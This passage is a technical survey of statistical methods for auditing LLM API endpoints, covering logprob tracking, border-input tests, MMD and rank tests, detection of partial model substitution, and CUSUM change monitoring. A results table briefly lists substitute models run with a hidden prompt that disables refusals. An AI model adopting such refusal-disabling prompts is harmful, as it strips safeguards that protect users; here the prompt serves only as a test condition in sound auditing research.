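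They explain the gap by LoRA's low rank. Any matrix breaks down into independent components, whose strengths are its singular values *σ*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *σ*<sub>2</sub> ≥ …. The size of a full update is the square root of the sum of all the *σ<sub>i</sub>*². The best rank-8 approximation keeps only the eight strongest components, so it is smaller:

$$\|A_8\|=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_8^2}\ \le\ \|A\|$$

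This can account for only a small part of the gap. The weight matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B have at most 896 singular values. The squares of the eight largest must make up at least 8/896 of the sum of all the squares, so keeping only those eight can shrink an update by a factor of at most √112, or about 11. The measured ratios are between 250 and 3,000.

The training settings probably explain much of the rest. TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention layers, while full fine-tuning changes every layer. LoRA normally starts with one of its two narrow matrices at zero, so the correction grows slowly at first. TinyChange also uses the same very low learning rate, 10<sup>−6</sup>, for both, although engineers usually train LoRA at a much higher rate. A provider's LoRA update may therefore be much easier to detect than the ones in the benchmark.

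### Which endpoints allow these tests

Logprob tracking works only if the API returns logprobs. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs. Azure and Fireworks returned five per output token, xAI returned eight, and the other providers that supported logprobs returned 20.

Providers can also restrict access. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Newer models often give less access than older ones. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from GPT-5 models, although one developer did get logprobs from GPT-5.1.

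Providers have a reason to withhold logprobs, because researchers have used them to work out a proprietary model's internal dimensions and part of its final layer. Chauvin argues that this danger doesn't apply to open-weight models or to those well behind the frontier, and that providers should return logprobs for both. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee studied how to tell whether an API serves a descendant of a known model. Even one logprob per token was enough for their screening method, which failed completely without it.

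B3IT works on many more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, for border inputs at temperature zero. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after some visible reasoning. Between 66% and 69% had the five border inputs that B3IT is designed to use. The survey covered only inexpensive endpoints, so it shows little about the most capable models.

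The same model can have border inputs at one provider and none at another. In an earlier search, Chauvin and colleagues found dozens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. If a prompt is a border input at one provider, its odds of being one at another provider of the same model are 2.4 times those of other prompts. Between different models, the odds ratio is 1.07, which indicates almost no relationship.

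A tester therefore has to search each endpoint separately, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. Leshin and colleagues see this as a drawback and add that the tester may need to search again after every change, because the old prompts may no longer be on a border. Their own method uses fixed prompts, which avoids the problem but takes 800 requests per check, compared with 15 for B3IT.

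Reasoning models are a more serious obstacle, because the first token they generate belongs to the reasoning, which many APIs hide. This ruled out two endpoints in the survey, both serving OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock. The problem also affects some of the leading models of late 2026. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn off that model's reasoning, and the API omits the reasoning text by default. Users can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2 either, and a low token limit can run out before any visible text appears. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers not to set the temperature.

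B3IT as designed can't monitor such endpoints. A tester could instead compare the first word of the visible answer, but would have to pay for the reasoning every time. The answers would also vary with the reasoning before them, so the test would lose the sensitivity that comes from ties at temperature zero.

### Changes that do not reach the first token

Some changes don't affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by raising the probability of the end-of-text token. They consider such changes rare, since most realistic changes involve the weights.

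Changes to the sampling settings may be more common. Logprobs at *T* = 1 are the same whatever temperature the provider uses, so logprob tracking would not detect a provider sampling at the wrong temperature. B3IT would also miss this error if temperature zero still worked correctly. The MMD test on longer completions detected wrong temperatures nearly every time, so it remains useful as an occasional check.

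A one-letter prompt is also unlike ordinary traffic. Some providers may send requests to different versions of a model depending on their content, and a tester who sends only "x" would learn nothing about the version that handles long documents. A provider could also hide a change by recognising such prompts and answering them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think that this would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

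Both methods work best when a change affects every request. If a provider sends one request in ten to a different model, the 15 answers in a B3IT check include one or two from that model on average, and none 21% of the time.

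## Detecting another model mixed into part of the traffic

In partial substitution, an endpoint answers some requests with the advertised model and the rest with a different one. A provider might do this deliberately to cut costs, or by accident through a routing error. Most studies assume that each request goes to the other model with a fixed probability *ρ*. If *P* is the advertised model's distribution of answers and *R* is the substitute's, the endpoint's distribution is

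$$Q=(1-\rho)P+\rho R$$

### Why a small fraction is hard to detect

Mixing in a fraction *ρ* of another model's answers moves the endpoint's average features only that fraction of the way towards the other model's. The squared MMD therefore shrinks by *ρ*²:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

The required sample size grows as one over the square of the substituted fraction, so detecting 10% substitution takes about 100 times as many completions as detecting full substitution. If 250 completions per side can detect a complete switch, detecting a 10% mixture would take about 25,000 per side.

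Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B with answers from 8-bit copies mixed in. The test could detect the copies when they supplied every answer. When they supplied 20%, its power was about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The squared distance scales with the square of the fraction, so at 20% it is only 4% of its full value, which is consistent with the low power.

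A test that collects enough answers to find a 10% mixture will also find small, harmless differences in how providers run the same model. Cai and colleagues warn that the MMD between two copies of one model can be large even when a reputable provider, such as Together AI, serves one of them. They cite Gao and colleagues' audit for this, although Together AI passed every test in it. Pape and colleagues provide better support for the warning, because they measured a large effect of the inference engine on benchmark scores.

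### Counting odd answers

When only a small part of the traffic goes to another model, most answers still come from the advertised model, but the few that don't may look very unusual for it. Averaging over all the answers dilutes the effect of those few, but counting unusual answers can detect them.

Suppose a tester has a rule that labels some answers as odd. It labels a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers and a much smaller fraction *a* of the advertised model's. If *a* is close to zero, the tester can raise an alarm at the first odd answer. The probability of seeing at least one in *n* answers is at least 1 − (1 − *ρq*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so to keep the probability of a miss below *β* the tester needs about

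$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\rho q}$$

The required sample grows only as 1/*ρ*. Zhang and colleagues prove this and show that it fails when the advertised model also gives odd answers often. The number of odd answers then varies by chance, so the tester has to find a small rise in a noisy count, and the required sample grows as 1/*ρ*² again.

The table shows how many answers are needed from the endpoint for 95% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, if half of the substitute's answers are odd. The last column is for an MMD test that needs 50 completions per side to detect full substitution.

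| Fraction from the substitute | Count, advertised model almost never odd | Count, advertised model odd 5% of the time | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 59 | 350 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 119 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 598 | 26,500 | 500,000 |

A test on 59 answers keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% only if the advertised model gives an odd answer no more than about once in 1,200. With 598 answers, the limit is once in 12,000. Confirming such a low rate takes a large reference sample, so the test reduces only the number of answers the tester collects from the endpoint.

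Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models for random strings and found that the number of queries needed to detect substitution grew roughly as 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of traffic sent to the other model. For a typical pair of models, reaching an AUC of 0.95 took about 8 queries at 40% substitution, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs because the two models' answers were too similar. The researchers' practical test, which estimates in advance how often the original model gives odd answers and guards more strictly against false alarms, needs a number of samples that grows as 1/*ρ*².

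### Ranking one answer among many

If the advertised model's weights are public, the tester can use a local copy to judge how unusual each of the endpoint's answers is. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint once and to the local copy 100 times, then find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the local ones.

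The ranking uses a score for each answer. At each position in the answer, the local model orders all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the answer's tokens' places in these orders, so a higher score means less likely tokens. If an answer's four tokens were in 1st, 1st, 3rd and 20th place, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 3.00)/4, or about 1.02. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four others, including the answer's log-probability, and found that it separated models best.

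If *s* is the score of the endpoint's answer and *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>m</sub>* are the scores of the local answers to the same prompt, the rank is

$$r=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j:s_j<s\}+U\cdot\#\{j:s_j=s\}\Big)$$

Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the local answers, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks unlikely tokens produces too many ranks near 1.

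The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. With *n* prompts and the ranks sorted from lowest to highest, the statistic is

$$W=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-1/2}{n}\right)^2$$

With only four prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.66, which is significant because the statistic exceeds about 0.46 by chance only 5% of the time.

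To measure power, Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, a temperature of 0.5 and answers of up to 30 tokens. The MMD test also used 100 answers from the endpoint, ten to each of ten prompts. The researchers varied the substituted fraction from 0% to 100% and reported the average power over that range. This average is the area under the curve of power against the substituted fraction, which is different from the ROC AUC used elsewhere. A test that detects nothing scores about 0.05.

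| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that disables refusals | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test does best against the hidden prompts and most of the 4-bit copies. Neither test is much use against 8-bit copies. Even a test that scores 0.64 misses another model when it serves only a small fraction of the traffic. If a test had no power below some fraction and full power above it, a score of 0.64 would mean that fraction was 36%.

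The *ρ*² problem also affects ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts the test needs grows as one over the squared distance between the distribution of ranks and an even spread, and partial substitution multiplies that squared distance by *ρ*². Ranking has the practical advantage that the tester pays for only one answer per prompt and can use ordinary user questions. A 100-prompt test requires generating 10,000 local answers, but the tester can reuse them for other endpoints that claim to serve the same model with the same settings.

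The rank test is also less sensitive to some trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's API, the MMD test rejected the endpoint every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The API was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

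Both tests were meant to have a false alarm rate of 5%. When the only change was from one Nvidia chip to another, the rate was 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for MMD, depending on the model.

### Fitting a temperature before counting

A provider that samples at a slightly different temperature changes the whole distribution of ranks, so the rank test can mistake a different setting for a different model. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, tries to distinguish the two. It assumes that a change of settings makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, while partial substitution adds a few very surprising answers. Like the rank test, it needs only text from the endpoint, but the tester must have the advertised model's weights.

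The tester sends, for example, 200 different prompts and runs the local model over each answer to find the probability it would have given each token. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The local model also gives the surprisal to expect at each position, *H<sub>t</sub>*, and its variance, *σ<sub>t</sub>*². If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the actual surprisal of token *t*, the score of the whole answer at temperature *T* is

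$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The score is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is more surprising than expected. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%. The model would produce two of the unlikely tokens on average, so an answer with two of them has a score of 0. Six unlikely tokens give a score of 2.98, and seven give 3.73. The model would produce seven or more in only about 0.2% of answers.

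The next step can correct for an endpoint that samples at a different temperature from the one the tester requested, such as 0.7 instead of 0.5. The tester recomputes all 200 scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. A few answers from another model change this fitted temperature only slightly. In one experiment, 10% substitution moved it from 0.50 to 0.57.

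The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester generates answers from the local model under each of 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use. These include different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, a default system prompt, penalties for repetition, and 8-bit or 4-bit weights. For each configuration, the tester simulates 2,000 audits to find the count that an honest endpoint would exceed only 5% of the time. The threshold is the largest of these counts, so the false-alarm rate should be no more than 5% for any configuration on the list.

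This list determines what the test can detect. It includes quantized copies of the advertised model, so the test is not meant to catch a provider that serves one. The test can also raise a false alarm when the list omits a harmless setting. For example, one endpoint whose provider documents adding its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

### Results on live endpoints

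The researchers collected answers from 26 endpoints that they judged honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma 4 31B. They based this judgement on providers' descriptions and a short check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain which weights each one served. They tested answers of up to 30 tokens at temperature 0.5, and answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings.

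The partially substituted traffic combines real API answers from other models with answers from a local copy of the advertised model. The substitute is either the previous release of Qwen or a cheaper model from the Gemma 4 family. The table shows results for 200 requests.

| Advertised model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate | Odd answers allowed | Power at 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
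| Qwen, short | 3.5% | 7 | 33% |
| Qwen, long | 0.2% | 5 | 69% |
| Gemma, short | 0.3% | 8 | 89% |
| Gemma, long | 6.9% | 5 | 100% |

The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, above the planned 5% but below the preset 10% limit for live endpoints. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The experiments covered 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of them, with a median of 99%. The other three involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised Qwen model.

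The method failed almost completely in one of those three, where the developer's own platform served long answers from Qwen3.6-27B. Power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. When another provider served the same substitute, power was 69% with 200 requests and 10% substitution. The platform's settings probably made the older model's answers look typical of the newer one. Collecting more answers does not help if the substitute's answers rarely score above 3.

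The results also don't follow the 1/*ρ* rule for the closest substitutes. With short answers from the main Qwen substitute, 100 requests at 10% substitution gave 19% power. Under the 1/*ρ* rule, 200 requests would have given similar power at 5%, but it took 400 to reach 17%. For the Gemma substitute, 100 requests at 10% gave 56% power and 400 at 5% gave 51%. Halving the fraction took about four times as many requests for similar power, as the 1/*ρ*² rule predicts. A likely reason is that some honest configurations produce several odd answers per 200, so the test cannot raise an alarm at the first one.

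### How fair is the comparison with older tests?

The rank and MMD tests are the two older tests that had no power against 10% substitution in 200 short answers. *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of both, which tolerate the same list of configurations. Its MMD version used only two answers per prompt, while Gao and colleagues used ten, and fewer answers per prompt make the test less sensitive. But in a separate check on Qwen, the MMD test had no power even with ten answers per prompt and 25% substitution.

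The older tests' main handicap was probably the threshold. It had to be high enough to accept every temperature on the list, and neither test corrected for temperature. When the researchers removed the temperature correction from their own method and scored every answer at *T* = 1, its power also fell to zero in three of the four settings. The results are good evidence for fitting the temperature, but weaker evidence that counting odd answers is better than ranking them. A fairer comparison would give the rank test a temperature correction too.

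The method used to fit the temperature also affects the test's power. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, gives more weight to answers with a large variance in surprisal. Weighting all answers equally produced nearly the same temperature but left fewer odd answers under honest configurations. For long Qwen answers, equal weighting lowered the threshold from 10 to 5 and raised power from 6% to 69%.

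### Models without public weights

For closed models such as GPT and Claude, the tester can collect reference answers from the developer's own API and compare them with answers from a reseller's endpoint. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure factual questions to which the advertised model reliably gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Another model will often answer differently.

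Each request in this test contains up to ten questions, all answered by one model, so the test treats each group of questions as a single observation. When every group was sent twice, the share of answers that had to come from cheap models for the test to reach 95% power ranged from 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same class as the advertised model, the required share ranged from 22% to 55%. These figures come from mixing stored answers for eight pairs of models.

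Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested two more recent models in a similar way, comparing accuracy on 25 questions asked five times each:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected at 10% | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% |

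GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, can supply a quarter of the answers with little chance of detection. Even these detection figures are optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in.

A substitution can also begin partway through a conversation. Earlier messages influence a model's style, so reference answers from new conversations are misleading. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) ran an MMD test with such references on nine unchanged models. On long conversations, the test wrongly flagged each one as changed in 55% to 100% of trials.

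Tian's alternative, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and ranks the endpoint's reply among the official ones by how typical it looks. With four official replies, a reply from the official model still has a one-in-five chance of looking the least typical, so a single-turn test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect at most 25% of substitutions. LINEUP therefore combines ranks across turns. After four turns, it detected 81% of substituted conversations, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

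### Estimating the substituted fraction

After an alarm, the count of odd answers can also show roughly how much of the traffic another model handles. If a fraction *f* of the endpoint's answers are odd, Zhang and colleagues estimate the substituted fraction as

$$\hat\rho=\frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

Suppose 2% of the advertised model's answers and 60% of the substitute's are odd. If 8% of the endpoint's answers are odd, the substitute's estimated share of the traffic is (8 − 2)/(60 − 2), or about 10%. When the substitute is unknown, the tester can assume that all of its answers are odd, which gives a minimum share of about 6%, before allowing for sampling error. In tests with known substitutes, the estimates were off by about four percentage points on average.

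In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead ask the endpoint to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. They then find which substitute model, and what share of the traffic going to it, would make the observed choices most likely. In simulations, the error shrank as they added requests. Both methods assume that every request has the same chance of going to the substitute. If routing depends on the length or subject of a request, the estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test.

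## Monitoring with CUSUM and dating the change

A tester who runs a fixed test every hour at the 1% level can expect about 88 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changes. Lowering the level to 1 in 8,760 cuts this to about one a year but makes each test less likely to detect a real change. Each test also uses only its own data, so a small change that falls short of the threshold in one hour will usually fall short in the next. A monitor that combines evidence across hours can detect such a change without raising more false alarms.

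In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for using monitors of this kind on deployed models. Xie proposes scoring each interaction, for example by whether the model refused, and watching the scores for a lasting shift. This position paper has no experiments and covers whole systems, including their users. Scores from real conversations also shift when users start asking different questions, so a tester interested only in the endpoint should keep sending the same prompts.

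### Run length and delay

An observation can be a single answer or a statistic from a whole check. The change point, *κ*, is the position of the last observation before the change. Let *T* be the position of the observation at which the monitor raises its alarm. The average run length is the expected value of *T* if no change occurs. If a change does occur, the detection delay is *T* − *κ*.

Even with an average run length of 8,760 hourly observations, or one year, a monitor has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in the first year if false alarms are equally likely at every hour. The run length is measured in observations, so a tester who collects 15 answers an hour and updates the monitor after each one will reach 8,760 observations in about 24 days.

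The delay depends partly on the answers that came just before the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes two ways to handle this. Gary Lorden measured the delay after the worst possible run of earlier answers, while Moshe Pollak averaged the delay over earlier answers.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method, CUSUM, in 1954. It requires the probability of each answer *y* before the change, *p*(*y*), and after it, *q*(*y*). Each answer adds its log-likelihood ratio, ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)), to the sum. This ratio is positive if the answer is more likely after the change than before it.

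If the tester knew that the change, if any, came right after answer *κ*, they could add up the ratios from answer *κ* + 1 onwards. Without that knowledge, they compute the sum for every possible *κ* and keep the largest:

$$S_t=\max_{0\le\kappa\le t}\ \sum_{i=\kappa+1}^{t}\ln\frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}$$

The sum for *κ* = *t* has no terms and equals zero, so *S<sub>t</sub>* is never negative. There is no need to store the old answers, because the same number comes from a simple recursion:

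$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{q(y_t)}{p(y_t)}\Big),\qquad S_0=0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when *S<sub>t</sub>* reaches a threshold *h*. As *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026) explains, this happens as soon as the data are at least *e<sup>h</sup>* times as likely under a change at some date as under no change.

Suppose a border input, a prompt whose top two answers are tied, has been returning "Yes" and "No" equally often, and the tester wants to know if "Yes" falls to 10%. Each "Yes" then adds ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, and each "No" adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. With a threshold of 3, which is too low for real use but keeps the example short, twelve answers might go like this:

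| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *S<sub>t</sub>* | 0 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 2.35 | 2.94 | 3.53 |

The alarm comes at answer 12. The sum was last zero after answer 6, so the best estimate is that the change came between answers 6 and 7. According to *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the last reset is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point because it is the value of *κ* with the largest sum. A tester who stores the time of every answer can convert this estimate into a date.

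That date is only an estimate. If the change came after answer 8, the two "No" answers just before it were due to chance, and nothing in the data would show this. The estimate is usually within several answers of the true change point for a shift this large, but for a shift from 50% to 45% it can easily be off by several hundred answers, or weeks of hourly queries.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold of *h* = ln *A* guarantees an average run length of at least *A*, meaning that a false alarm takes at least *A* observations on average. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) credits this result to Lorden, whose proof treats CUSUM as a series of one-sided tests, one starting at each observation. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio from any given start has at most a 1/*A* chance of ever reaching *A*, which implies the bound.

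Lorden also showed that the delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln A}{D(q\,\|\,p)},\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount that each answer adds to the sum after the change. The sum has to climb to ln *A*, so dividing ln *A* by *D* gives the number of answers needed. In the limit of large *A*, no other monitor with the same average run length needs fewer. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal.

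For *A* = 8,760, the threshold is 9.08. If the share of "Yes" answers falls from 50% to 10%, the divergence is 0.368 and the monitor detects the change in about 25 queries. A fall from 50% to 45% has a divergence of only 0.0050, so detecting it takes about 1,800 queries.

The threshold ln *A* is conservative, especially for small shifts. In the second case, the actual average run length is nearly two million answers. Lowering the threshold to about 3.8 would reduce the average run length to 8,760 answers and the delay to about 600. For a border input, a tester can find the right threshold by simulating coin tosses.

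The threshold grows only with the logarithm of *A*, so monitoring many endpoints increases detection time only moderately. To get one false alarm a year across 100 endpoints, each monitor needs an average run length of 876,000. This raises the threshold from 9.08 to 13.7 and makes detection take about 50% longer.

The tester also has to choose *q* before knowing what will change. This table shows the approximate delay for three designs, all with a threshold of 9.08:

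| CUSUM designed for a fall in "Yes" to | Delay if it falls to 10% | Delay if it falls to 30% | Delay if it falls to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| 30% | 36 | 110 | Unreliable |
| 45% | 120 | 260 | 1,800 |

"Unreliable" means that the sum still tends to fall after the change, so the monitor reaches its threshold only by chance. A monitor designed for large shifts misses small ones, whereas one designed for small shifts catches both, though it detects large shifts more slowly than a monitor designed for them. None of the three designs would catch a rise in "Yes" answers, which requires a second CUSUM running in the other direction. Adding ln 2, or 0.69, to both thresholds keeps the combined false-alarm rate about the same.

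A tester can also estimate *q* from the last *w* answers. The best *w* depends on the size of the shift, so *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) suggests running several windows in parallel.

Lorden's formula gives the delay of an ideal monitor, and a real one can be far slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to the features a detector uses to find where a model's answer starts to include made-up claims. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, and it caught fewer than a third. Itkin found that the detector's score captured only about 22% of the information in its inputs, which accounts for much of the gap.

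### Scores with a slack term

For most prompts the tester knows neither distribution exactly. A common substitute is to reduce each observation to a number, such as the logprob of the usual first token, and standardize it with the mean and standard deviation of the reference sample. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is the standardized score, the sum becomes

$$C_t=\max(0,\ C_{t-1}+z_t-k)$$

The slack, *k*, makes the sum drift downwards while nothing has changed. For normally distributed scores, this is, up to a scale factor, the CUSUM for an upward shift of 2*k* standard deviations, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Reversing the sign of *z<sub>t</sub>* lets the monitor detect downward shifts.

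With *k* = 0.5 and independent normal scores, a threshold of about 7.2 gives an average run length of 8,760 observations. CUSUM then detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 15 observations. A rule that tests each score separately would need a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations to match that run length, and would take about 280 observations to detect the same shift. CUSUM is slower for very large shifts, such as four standard deviations, where it takes 2.6 observations on average and the single-score rule takes 1.6.

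These figures also assume that the reference mean is exact. The mean of 24 scores has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. If the reference mean is too low by that much, every later score looks slightly high, and the average run length drops from 8,760 to about 800. With 1,000 reference scores, an error of one standard error lowers the average run length only to about 5,800. Monitoring therefore needs a larger reference sample than a single test does.

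### Kernel methods for whole completions

A single score can miss changes in parts of the answer it doesn't measure. MMD compares whole completions, and a tester can recompute it as new ones arrive.

*Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) compares a sliding window of recent observations with reference data. The latest *B* observations form a test block, and each new observation replaces the oldest one in the block. The method draws *N* blocks of the same size from a large reference sample, computes the squared MMD between the test block and each of them, and averages the results. It then divides the average by the standard deviation expected under no change and raises an alarm when the resulting statistic exceeds a threshold *b*.

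Li and colleagues derived a formula for the average run length, which grows roughly as *e*<sup>*b*²/2</sup>, where *b* is the threshold. With blocks of 20, the formula gives about 8,100 observations for a threshold of 3.5 and about 52,000 for a threshold of 4. It assumes that the statistic is normally distributed, but the real distribution is skewed towards high values, so thresholds chosen with the formula tend to be too low. Li and colleagues also provide a correction for this.

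The paper compares the kernel method with Hotelling's *T*², a classical test for a shift in averages, on simulated data with an average run length of 5,000. When the mean of 20 normally distributed variables shifted, Hotelling's test had a delay of 2.5 observations and the kernel method 4.2. When the variance of five of the variables doubled, Hotelling's test had a delay of 25.5 observations and the kernel method 9.1. The simulations did not involve text, but a tester could apply the method to an API by treating the completions from one round of fixed prompts as a single observation and comparing rounds with the Hamming kernel.

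A fixed block reacts slowly because it still contains mostly old observations just after a change. Five observations after the change, only a quarter of a block of 20 is new, so the squared MMD is a sixteenth of its full value. A block of only the last five observations would have the full value and about four times the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio would be four times as high.

Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, therefore compute the statistic for every block size from two up to a maximum *w* and take the largest. The block size that gives the largest value also suggests how many observations ago the change occurred. In their simulations, this method usually detected changes sooner than the fixed-block version, though ordinary CUSUM was faster still when given the true *p* and *q*. They used a *w* of 50 or 80, and it needs to grow only with the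 logarithm of the average run length. If *w* is too small for the shift, the monitor may take unreasonably long to raise an alarm.

The average run length of a sliding-window monitor is hard to set precisely because successive windows share most of their data. If one window passes, the next probably will too, so a threshold that gives the first test the right false-alarm rate gives later tests a lower one. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, solve this by simulation:

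1. Split the reference sample at random into a large reference part and a short artificial stream. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Slide the window along each stream and compute the squared MMD at every step.
3. At the first step, choose the threshold that a fraction 1/*A* of the streams exceed, and discard those streams.
4. At each later step, choose a new threshold in the same way from the streams that remain. After as many steps as the window has observations, keep the threshold constant.

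With 1,000 reference observations and a window of 25, the actual run lengths of Cobb and colleagues' method came within about 1% of the target. Those of Li and colleagues' method were off by 20% to 25% on average, in either direction. The extra accuracy did not slow detection. The Python library alibi-detect includes Cobb and colleagues' method.

A tester with few reference completions can instead use a relative of CUSUM that Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. It is built from e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that a tester can check at any time. In their paper, 30 reference examples were enough to control the average run length.

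### The alarm rule in live logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues used a simpler rule to monitor live endpoints. It computes a statistic comparing adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses and raises an alarm when the statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They calculated the mean and standard deviation over 100 hourly values of the statistic.

The rule needs no model of the endpoint before or after the change, and it adjusts to how much each endpoint's logprobs fluctuate. With hourly queries, each window covers a full day, so a regular daily cycle affects both windows equally. The minimum of 1.0 prevents alarms about tiny shifts on very stable endpoints. The statistic also helps date a sudden change, because it peaks 24 hours after the change, when the boundary between the windows coincides with it.

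The rule's false-alarm rate is unknown. Chauvin and colleagues had no record of when providers really changed their models, so they could not count false alarms, and they do not report an average run length. There is no reason to expect the statistic to be normally distributed. If it were, it would exceed its mean by 12 standard deviations about once in 10<sup>33</sup> tries. Without that assumption, the best general bound is Cantelli's inequality, which puts the probability at no more than 1/(1 + 12²), or 1 in 145. At one check an hour, that allows up to about 60 false alarms a year.

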